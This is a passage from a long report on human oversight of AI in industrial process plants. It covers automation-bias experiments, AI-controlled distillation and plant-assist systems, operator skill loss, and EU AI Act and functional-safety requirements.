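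Letting people experience failures in training helps, though perhaps only with the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared 24 participants, some of whom had seen a diagnostic aid miss faults during training while others had only been told that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults later relied less on its alarms and overlooked fewer faults themselves, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. By the same logic, training mill operators to work without a forecast doesn't prepare them for a forecast that is plausible but wrong.

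A wrong output also seems to do more harm than a missing one. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes a process-control experiment in which participants used an aid that performed perfectly for several trials and then either became unavailable or gave a wrong answer. Both failures reduced accuracy, but the wrong answer reduced it much more. This supports hiding a forecast when the model meets conditions it wasn't tested for, even though operators will complain about the missing forecast.

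Experienced professionals can be misled by a model's mistakes too, though students may be easier to mislead. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

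### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The experiments closest to a modern control room used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, divided 92 participants into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. Each group had everything the previous one had, plus one more form of support:

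- Group 1 had ordinary alarms and procedures on paper.
- Group 2 had alarms sorted by priority.
- Group 3 had the procedures on the screen.
- Group 4 had an AI adviser that detected the fault early, described the likely consequences and listed the steps to take, shortened to fit the current situation.

Each participant faced a failed pressure controller, then a failed nitrogen supply, and finally a cooling fault that could have overheated the reactor while many alarms went off. In the first two scenarios, the group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster than Group 3 and had fewer alarms to handle. In the third, the AI-advised group acknowledged more alarms, but its failure rate wasn't significantly different from Group 3's.

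The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in that third scenario:

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary alarms | 22% | 31% |
| 2: prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| 3: on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4: AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The two models rank the AI group differently, third in one and first in the other. This is probably partly because the regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so it assumes that each added form of support changes the result in the same direction, while the network can rate each group separately. With about 20 people in each group, neither ranking is very reliable. The safest conclusion is that sorting the alarms helped in the hardest scenario, since Group 2 failed significantly less often than Group 1, but that it is unclear whether the AI advice added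 any benefit.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is the main source on workload and awareness. The study compared 47 participants in the same simulated plant, about half of them with AI advice. Those with advice reported a lower workload, reacted faster and set the controls closer to the values in the procedure, but in the end they recovered the plant only about as well as those without it. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the written procedure.

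Participants also scored lower on situation awareness when they used AI. Situation awareness is roughly how well someone understands what the plant is doing and where it is heading. The paper's results and discussion both report this, but its abstract reports that awareness increased. The results section also rates overall performance higher without AI, while the discussion rates it higher with AI. The detailed results are a better guide than the abstract, and a related paper by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues supports them on awareness. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) reports better performance and less mental effort, but warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system. The same research group wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

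Neither Abbas and colleagues nor Amazu and colleagues describe giving participants deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggested settings as "ideally optimal" and use the distance from them as a measure of human error. If the advice is always right, p is 1 and the formula reduces to a, so the experiment can measure only how readily people accept good advice. Participants who followed the suggestions closely did better, but this setup guaranteed that result, and someone who followed them without watching the plant would have done no worse.

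This makes the lower awareness hard to interpret. It may be harmless, because people with good advice have less to keep track of, or it may be why they would miss a mistake. Amazu and colleagues found that participants who rated their awareness low were more likely to fail. But the failure may have caused the low rating, since people who have just overheated a reactor will probably rate themselves low.

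### Single sessions and months of use

The number of mistakes that each participant faced, and what came before them, differ a lot between these experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Experience with the AI | Wrong outputs per person | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCAMS, Manzey and colleagues | 42 students with an aid | 18 right diagnoses in one day, after practice | 1 | 57% |
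| Circuit boards, Senoner and colleagues | 48 factory workers | One session of up to 35 minutes | 5 of 200 | 86% with scores, 97% with heat maps |
| Chest X-rays, Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists | One session of up to 35 minutes | 5 of 50 | 58% with scores, 51% with heat maps |
| Mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 10 right suggestions | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
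| Formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues | 87 people, mostly students | Three scenarios of up to 18 minutes | None reported | Not measurable |

None of these tests lasted long enough to show what happens after months of use. An operator who sees two forecasts per shift from a model that is 95% accurate will meet a wrong one about every ten shifts. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews earlier research and reports that people are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is very reliable. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a good model's mistakes in daily use than in a test where 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

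Fewer mistakes can get through even when operators catch a smaller share of them. If a model improves from 95% to 98% accuracy and operators correct 10% of its mistakes instead of 30%, the number of uncorrected mistakes in 2,000 forecasts falls from 70 to 36. The mill is better off unless the remaining mistakes are the expensive ones, which is possible because improving a model on ordinary days does little for its accuracy during rare process upsets.

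*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. The paper proposes measuring several effects separately. To illustrate with a made-up example from the mill, suppose operators without a forecast make the right decision 90% of the time.

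- The immediate effect is what happens on first use. If the operators now decide correctly 94% of the time, it is +4 points.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use. If the figure drifts down to 91%, it is −3 points.
- The global effect is the sum of the two, here +1 point.
- The skilling effect appears when someone takes the model away. If operators who have got used to it then manage only 87%, it is −3 points compared with colleagues who never had it.

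From a single session, the mill would estimate a gain of 4 points, four times what it would actually get. A single session can also underestimate the gain, because people may learn when to trust a model and get better with practice.

Many trials show participants the AI's output for some cases and hide it for others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give a biased result, because using the AI for one case may change how someone later decides without it. They recommend that some people use the AI throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at different times. A mill with five shift teams could use a similar design when it introduces a forecast, although five teams are too few for a precise answer.

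### Language models and the three groups

The AI in these experiments produced a score, a diagnosis or a short list of steps. An assistant based on a language model can also explain fluently why the pulp is heading for 34 and answer follow-up questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but the studies it reviews didn't test this directly. Such an assistant could also help if operators asked it what would prove the forecast wrong. A test would have to include fluent explanations of wrong forecasts, which are easy to arrange in a simulator.

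None of the experiments in the table compares operators, domain experts and AI specialists. The Siemens sample included quality engineers and team leaders as well as manufacturing employees, but the main results combine them. In 2023, Mendoza and colleagues proposed an experiment on tailored explanations that would cover all three groups. They expected people to find these explanations more understandable, useful and trustworthy.

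A clear explanation of a wrong prediction could earn high ratings on all three counts. To test whether tailoring helps people catch mistakes, the experiment would need to include wrong predictions and report a and r for each group. It would also need to include kinds of mistakes that each group is able to spot. If the only mistakes were misaligned timestamps, the AI specialists would catch the most, and the result would be of little use in deciding who should check the forecasts at night.

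## What is left to oversee when AI adjusts the plant itself?

People who oversee closed-loop AI set limits on its actions beforehand rather than approving each one. They also watch for signs of trouble, take over when the AI can't handle a situation and decide when to switch it off. They make fewer decisions than before, but the remaining ones tend to be harder, and operators get less practice at them. In the best-documented case, a distillation column in Japan, operators who stop the AI have to adjust two valves by hand, which is the job it took over.

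### One control cycle

Suppose a learned controller can change the digester's cooking temperature, now 160 °C, and its model forecasts a kappa number of 34. One cycle could involve five layers:

1. The AI proposes a setpoint of 165 °C.
2. A limit check, a few lines of ordinary code, compares this with limits that process engineers have set. They allow 158 to 162 °C and no more than one degree of change per hour, so the check passes on 161 °C.
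3. The ordinary controller opens the steam valve a little to reach 161 °C.
4. If the valve sticks open and the temperature reaches 166 °C, an alarm sounds and the operator takes over.
5. If the operator can't stop the rise, the separate safety system, which has to meet functional safety standards, cuts off the steam.

These layers work well against large or sudden errors but can miss small ones. By the H-factor formula, raising the temperature from 160 °C to 162 °C cooks pulp about 19% faster, so over a whole cook an H-factor of 1,000 becomes about 1,190. If each extra 100 points lower kappa by about 2, as in the earlier example, pulp heading for a kappa of 34 will come out at about 30. But if the forecast is wrong and the pulp was heading for 30, it will come out at about 26, below the target zone, even though the AI stayed within its limits and no alarm sounded.

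The engineers could limit the AI to one degree either way. It could then lower kappa by at most about 2 points, which would leave good pulp at 28, inside the target zone. But it could bring the undercooked pulp down only from 34 to 32, the upper edge of the zone. Any range wide enough to correct the undercooked pulp fully would also let the AI overcook good pulp.

The first four layers may also share a temperature sensor, and if it reads three degrees low, the alarm will sound three degrees late.

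Good control can hide a fault. As a heater slowly clogs, the controller opens the steam valve further to keep the temperature on target. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to fall. The operator therefore needs to see the valve position and how often the AI reaches its limits, as well as the temperature.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The Japanese column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used to set two of its valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't keep the liquid level steady and make good use of waste heat, especially when the weather changed. In 2022, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa took over both valves at the plant in Yokkaichi, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The AI sets the valve positions directly, so this system lacks the third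 layer of the digester example.

The AI learned on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (Chemical Processing, 2023) that the AI needed about 30 trials.

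According to Yokogawa (2022), the team next ran the AI on past data, to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems, and then on live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Past data can't fully test a controller, because they show the results of the operators' valve settings and not what would have happened with the AI's. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the AI's proposed valve positions by hand before the team let it act alone. The plant kept its existing safety functions and had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned.

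The AI then ran the valves for 35 days, five more than the project required. Yokogawa reports that all the product met the specification and that people basically only had to monitor. But a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from nervous operators, who asked whether they could stop the AI because it did things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa doesn't say what they were told.

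After almost a year, ENEOS Materials adopted the AI permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control, but a footnote limits the comparison to steam used to maintain the liquid level, so this isn't a saving for the whole plant. Yokogawa also announced that the same control model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but later reported that a new version started after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old version still worked when the team replaced it. This matters for oversight because a controller that still works after changes to the plant needs less attention from specialists than one they have to update each time.

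All of these figures come from the companies, and they don't cover how often operators have stopped the AI or how it behaved in a serious upset. One employee puts its reliability at 100%, which is worrying because people who trust it that much may be less likely to notice when it fails.

Plant staff also say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. For these two valves, normal operation meant manual control, and the same staff say a person can't operate both valves at once, as the AI does.

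### Honeywell's system at Borouge

Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June as a control-room platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions". It had demonstrated the system live at the Ruwais complex of Borouge International, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi.

Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), a report from Honeywell's own user conference, gives the clearest example of an automatic action. When a sensor drifts, the software can replace its reading with a calculated value. Any controller that relies on the sensor then responds to that value, so the software can affect the process without directly moving a valve. Klymenko's work on sensor drift showed that it can be very hard to tell a drifting sensor from a changing process. If the software replaces a correct reading, the controller could move the process away from its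 target while the screen shows it on target.

Honeywell's Colin Hams says that process experts verify the response to each situation before operators can use it, and that the software doesn't make up responses while the plant is running. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the software can guide operators through a response or carry out approved actions itself, and that by default Experion has no access to the safety controller. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), another Honeywell employee says users can pause the software, review its plan and decide whether to allow it, so "the operator is still in control". That is true if the software waits for an answer, but if it acts first, it is true only if the operator notices in time. Honeywell doesn't say which arrangement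 Borouge used, which actions the software took without approval or how often operators stopped it.

The evidence of benefits is also thin. Borouge's January statement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), mentions the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20% and cut operating costs by up to 15%, but gives no baseline or method. Honeywell says that in several pilots the software made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. It gives no figures for false predictions or missed alarms, which operators would need in order to know how seriously to take a warning.

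### Systems that only advise

Other recently announced systems sound similar but leave the decision to people. In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, an AI system that its Oxeno business uses at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. A dashboard recommends how to run the plant efficiently, for instance when separating 1-butene from similar molecules. The operator decides, and the AI changes nothing itself. Evonik reports using about 6% less steam per unit of product in the first applications.

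Evonik says that such plants often run with a safety margin to protect product quality, and that the models find conditions that balance quality against energy use. A smaller margin leaves less time to react, whether a person or an AI reduced it. For example, if a fault lowers purity by 0.1 percentage points an hour, the operator has four hours to correct it when purity starts 0.4 points above the specification, but only one hour when it starts 0.1 points above.

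Troubleshooting tools now divide the work among several AI agents. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes one agent that detects unusual behaviour, one that suggests remedies, one that records operators' observations and one that drafts the handover to the next shift. ControlRooms says its system is live at more than 30 plants. The four agents don't check each other independently if they share information. If the first misses a fault and the last leaves it out of the handover, the next shift will start unaware of it, so operators should still tell the next shift in their own words what worried them.

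### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Operators also have to monitor the automation and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

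Operators who take over need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner. But operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires unusual actions and more skill than normal running. This leads to her main irony, that operators may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced.

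The Yokkaichi operators fit this description well, since they were monitoring and phoned someone else when they were unsure. The column's AI differs from the ordinary controllers of 1983 because it moves valves in unfamiliar ways, so an operator who takes over first has to work out what it has been doing.

Automation suppliers draw a different conclusion from the same problem. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*, Vimal Kapur recommends more AI for refineries and other sites where people can no longer keep up with the exceptions. This could well reduce the total number of failures. Suppose operators handle 100 exceptions a year and get 2% wrong, so the plant has two failures a year. If AI handles all but two correctly and the operators, now out of practice, get 20% of the remaining two wrong, the plant has 0.4 failures a year.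 This is compatible with Bainbridge's claim that each remaining takeover is more likely to fail. The plant is worse off only if the two remaining exceptions are much more dangerous than the average one.

### What is known about skill loss and takeover

The evidence on loss of awareness is somewhat better than the evidence on loss of skill. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, participants with AI advice were less aware of what the plant was doing. They still made the changes themselves, so people who only watch might well lose track more. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, and that people often have to do it at short notice without knowing the full situation.

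In the control-room simulation by Manzey and colleagues, students who had used a diagnostic aid could still diagnose faults just as well without it. This seems to contradict the argument about skill, but the students had used the aid for only two hours on a single day, and Bainbridge was describing a decline over much longer periods. The Yokkaichi column has run under AI control for long enough to test this, but neither company has published a comparison of its operators' manual control before and since.

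Operators might get little practice at taking over from the AI. If a plant needs two takeovers a year and has five shift teams, each team will handle one about every two and a half years. Someone hired after the AI was installed may never have run the process by hand before their first emergency.

### Keeping operators able to take over

Simulators let operators practise emergencies that would be too dangerous or rare to practise in the plant. Uhde, a plant engineering company, offers a simulator on which ammonia-plant operators can train for normal running, start-up and shutdown. A plant that trains its AI on a simulator already has most of what it needs, and Hasegawa mentions that Yokogawa can adapt an existing training simulator for this purpose. But if the simulator leaves out a kind of fault, neither the AI nor the operators will have met it in training. Engineers should add faults from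 the plant's own history and from similar plants.

Operators can also run the real process by hand at regular intervals without losing much of the steam saving. If each of five teams controls the column manually for one eight-hour shift a month, that is 5 of about 90 shifts. Even if those shifts save no steam at all, a 40% saving falls only to about 38%. But the teams would mostly practise under calm conditions, which keeps up their feel for the valves better than their ability to diagnose a fault, so they still need the simulator to practise diagnosis.

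A gradual handover can help both when an AI takes over from operators and when it hands control back. When a plant introduces an AI, operators can first enter its proposals by hand, as they did in Yokkaichi, and learn how it behaves before it acts alone. Later, if the AI gets into difficulty, it can warn the operator before it reaches its limits. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant for power grids that sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low. Such warnings depend on the AI detecting its own difficulty, so a plant also needs alarms based on the process itself.

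Steady control can give operators more time to respond to a fault. Suppose a column's target level is 50%, its safety shutdown triggers at 90%, and a stuck valve raises the level by 2 percentage points a minute. If the level used to wander under manual control, the plant might have set the alarm at 70% to avoid constant false alarms, leaving operators ten minutes to react before the shutdown. If the AI keeps the level between 45% and 55%, engineers can lower the alarm to 60%, which gives operators fifteen minutes.

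### When to switch it off

Operators can make two opposite mistakes with the off switch. They may turn off a good controller because its actions look strange, as often happened with earlier model-based controllers, or leave a bad one running because they don't want to explain a lost shift of savings. The plant can make both less likely by agreeing on conditions beforehand. For the digester, these might be:

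- a sensor that the AI relies on has failed or disagrees with a second measurement
- the AI has been at one of its temperature limits for more than an hour
- the plant is starting up, or staff are deliberately running it in a way the AI wasn't tested for
- the operator can't tell what the AI is responding to and the process is moving away from its target

The last condition requires judgement, so operators should be free to act on it without phoning anyone first. They also need a planned next step for when they switch the AI off. In the digester, the ordinary controller can hold the last safe temperature, but on the Yokkaichi column a person has to start moving valves. If that person is busy with another alarm, turning the AI off could make matters worse. Turning it back on can wait until a process engineer and an AI specialist have found out what went wrong.

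### Making the watching a workable job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people experience oversight as work. The 12 participants were students and researchers in computer science and psychology who had graded before, not plant staff. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. They then discussed what they would need and designed interfaces on paper.

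Most participants began by grading the answers again, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless or bored. One participant who concentrated on preventing students from failing because of an AI error had a better experience than the rest. The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, contribute something meaningful and talk to other people doing the same work. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, and one separated finding errors from fixing them.

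An operator who tries to second-guess every valve movement is much like the participants who regraded every test. Giving each shift a few definite tasks, such as reviewing the times when the AI reached a limit and discussing anything odd with the next shift, would probably be more useful and less tedious. However, graders can return to a doubtful answer later, while an operator may have only minutes. Some participants wanted the AI to act like a colleague, which Faas et al. warn may increase bias. The workshops collected experiences and ideas, so they can't show whether the resulting designs would help anyone catch more errors.

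### Where the duties move

| | When AI recommends | When AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Judge each recommendation | Watch for departures, take over, switch the AI off |
| Domain experts | Validate the model and help with doubtful cases | Set the limits and alarm points, approve types of action in advance, define when the AI must be off |
| AI specialists | Keep the predictions accurate | Test how the controller behaves with failed sensors and stuck valves, and keep the previous version ready |

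Much of the judgement operators used to exercise during a shift now happens months earlier, when an engineer chooses limits and a specialist chooses tests. In Yokkaichi, JSR evaluated the AI's safety and validity, while Yokogawa built and maintained it, so some of the people with these duties worked for the supplier rather than the plant.

These engineers and specialists have to foresee the conditions in which the AI will operate. Suppose an engineer sets the digester's upper temperature limit at 162 °C in spring, when the mill uses chips that are hard to cook. In autumn, the mill switches to easier chips, and the AI, which has no information about the wood, overcooks them without exceeding the limit. The mill should therefore record who set each limit, which wood it applies to and when it expires, and have that engineer review it whenever the chips change.

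## What do law and safety standards require?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and the duties for those systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028. A model that forecasts pulp quality or saves steam usually isn't high-risk. Older safety rules, which already apply to many plants, rely mainly on a separate safety system that works regardless of what the AI or the operator does, and much less on someone noticing that a model is wrong.

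### When a plant's AI is high-risk

The AI Act became law in 2024. In July 2026, the EU amended it with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

AI can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies when the AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A safety component is a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property.

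A digester is a pressure vessel. If it needs an outside assessment and the supplier sells it with built-in AI that predicts a runaway rise in pressure and triggers a shutdown, that AI is high-risk. The European Commission gives almost the same example in *High-risk AI in regulated products*. The kappa forecast is not high-risk, because the Digital Omnibus excludes AI that a plant uses solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation and quality control.

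A system described as an optimiser still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's example is AI that times lift doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctioned. The reactor model that recommended faster feeding in August might count as one too, since it could start a runaway reaction. But it would also have to be part of a regulated product, and a lot of plant software runs on the control system without belonging to any one vessel or machine.

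AI can also be high-risk because of the infrastructure it protects. According to RTR, the Austrian regulator, this category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Pulp, steel and chemical production aren't on the list. In *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission counts an AI pressure sensor in a drinking water network as high-risk, but not a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of the tool.

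Some of these examples are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator". The Commission reasons that the second kind of system only adds to what the operator knows and has no direct safety function. A system can therefore be exempt from the oversight duties because a person checks its output, which is strange given that experiments show people often accept wrong advice.

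The examples come from draft guidelines, which aren't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, the AI Act's definition of a safety component is independent of the definitions in other product laws. A part's classification under pressure equipment law therefore doesn't settle whether it is a safety component under the AI Act.

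Even for the kappa forecast, every company that provides or uses AI at work must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, taking account of their training and how they will use the system. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. A mill could probably comply with a short course, but teaching operators that the model only makes forecasts would be more useful, because most of the Swedish operators misunderstood this.

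### Machinery and the new dates

The Omnibus also changed the rules for machinery. AI that stops a robot when someone enters its cell can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it.

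The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules have to reflect. The list includes Articles 13 and 14, on information and human oversight, but not Article 26, which requires the company using the AI to appoint competent overseers. A factory may therefore get a machine designed for oversight but have no duty under these rules to provide someone who can oversee it. Workplace safety law may fill part of this gap.

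| AI system | Where the oversight duties come from | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment, if the equipment needs an outside assessment | AI Act, though the Commission may limit duties that product law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added the requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
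| Kappa forecast or steam optimiser | No high-risk duties, only support for AI literacy | Already in force |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Process equipment often runs for decades, so an AI shutdown function that a plant installs in June 2028 could stay exempt for a long time. It isn't obvious whether retraining the model would count as a significant design change.

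### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

The AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. A mill that buys its AI is a deployer. A mill whose own data scientists build a system is both provider and deployer if it puts the system into service under its own name. The Act doesn't mention control-room operators, domain experts or AI specialists. It defines "operator" as a general term for providers, deployers, importers and other companies.

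Article 13 covers the information supplied with the system, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current wording. The Commission publishes the current texts of *Article 14*, on designing for oversight, and *Article 26*, on what deployers must do. The last column of this table is a suggestion based on each group's work, since Article 26 lets deployers organise oversight as they like.

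| Requirement | Legally responsible | Who could do it in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions give the tested accuracy, the conditions that affect it and known risks (Article 13) | Provider | AI specialists measure the errors, and domain experts identify conditions such as a new type of wood |
| Overseers can understand the system's limits and detect anomalies (Article 14) | Provider | Operators watch single outputs, and AI specialists watch for drift |
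| Overseers can remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | Operators, and engineers who review recommendations |
| Overseers can interpret the output correctly (Article 14) | Provider | Operators, with help from domain experts |
| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output (Article 14) | Provider | Operators |
| Overseers can stop the system in a safe state (Article 14) | Provider | Operators stop it, and domain experts define the safe state |
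| Overseers have competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | Managers, advised by all three groups |
| Input data are relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them (Article 26) | Deployer | AI specialists and domain experts |
| The company monitors the system, reports risks and suspends it if necessary (Article 26) | Deployer | Operators report, AI specialists investigate, and one named person suspends it |
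| The company keeps the system's logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | AI specialists |

The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a much weaker requirement than enabling them to resist it. In the simulated control room, nearly half of the students with a diagnostic aid accepted its wrong diagnosis despite a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

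Article 14 mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. At a plant like the one in Yokkaichi, stopping the software doesn't by itself make the process safe. A provider can supply the button but needs the plant's engineers to work out what should happen after someone presses it.

Six months of logs may also not be enough, because by autumn a plant could lawfully have deleted the records a specialist needs to reconstruct a forecast from the previous winter.

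Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't require employers to ask operators for their views.

### What older safety rules already demand

Process plants had safety rules long before they had AI. The main international standard for their safety systems is IEC 61511, which covers the sensors, logic and valves that shut equipment down. It requires plants to keep a failure in the ordinary control system from disabling the safety system. It also requires competent people at every stage, from design to maintenance, and a review of any modification before the plant makes it. The EU's Seveso III Directive, which applies to sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, requires trained staff with defined roles and a procedure for planned changes.

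IEC 61511 lets a plant credit its ordinary control system, including alarms that an operator has to answer, with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. The plant therefore has to assume that at least one dangerous situation in ten will get past this layer. Catching a plausible but wrong forecast is harder than responding to a clear alarm, so it would be unwise to assume a better success rate for operators overseeing AI.

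An AI optimiser can raise the risk of an accident even when the safety system is independent of it. Suppose a safety system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the process reaches the shutdown limit once in ten years, the plant can expect one dangerous failure in 1,000 years. If an AI optimiser then runs the process closer to the limit to save energy, and the process reaches the limit once a year, the plant can expect a dangerous failure every 100 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. Domain experts therefore need to check how often the AI causes shutdowns as well as whether the shutdowns work.

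Standards for AI inside the safety system are less developed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software, except at the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that is outside it but can affect it indirectly, such as the optimiser that causes more shutdowns. It has a separate category for AI that can't affect safety because engineers have isolated it.

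The report also sorts AI technology by whether engineers can show that it is safe. Existing standards are enough for some simple models. Other models need extra methods, and for some no adequate methods are known. Existing standards would probably not be enough for a neural network that decides when to shut down a reactor. The report only gives guidance, but ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

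For an ordinary process model, the most directly relevant text may be the guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with Australian and other partner agencies. It covers AI in operational technology (the computers and networks that run physical equipment), whether or not the AI is a safety component, so it would apply to the kappa forecast as well as to an AI that moves valves. The agencies want plants to understand the risks, train staff, use AI only with good reason, test models continuously, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary.

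### Can the required human oversee anything?

A company can appoint an overseer, provide a stop button and still have nobody who can catch a mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes this point in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists twelve assumptions about oversight that are often wrong. It isn't a legal interpretation. Most of its examples concern decisions about people, such as welfare claims, so some of the assumptions apply to process plants better than others.

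The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets a situation it can't handle, because it may detect high uncertainty and carry on anyway if nobody has built in a way to hand over. The digester model has the same problem if it gives a forecast for unfamiliar chips without a warning.

People with the authority to override a system cannot always use it. Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers were allowed to change the result. But the advisers had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Similar conditions could easily arise in a mill where one operator watches several lines and has a production target to meet.

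The EDPS also questions whether explanations help. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Article 13 requires information that helps people interpret outputs, but a provider could meet that requirement with an explanation that makes a wrong output more convincing.

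Bainbridge described the most basic problem in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes. Companies automate a task because the computer does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check the computer. The person can't verify each step in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". This is too pessimistic for jobs like inspecting circuit boards, where workers can see the defect themselves, but much closer to the truth for an operator checking a kappa forecast.

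The EDPS still sees human oversight as a safeguard, but only one of several, and says it can't make up for a defective system. Its proposals include enough time for review, training with examples of the system's failures, and protection from blame for people who override the system. When people rely heavily on a system that only gives advice, the EDPS also wants organisations to treat it as if it made the decisions itself. Under that approach, the grid system with a human checker would get more scrutiny.

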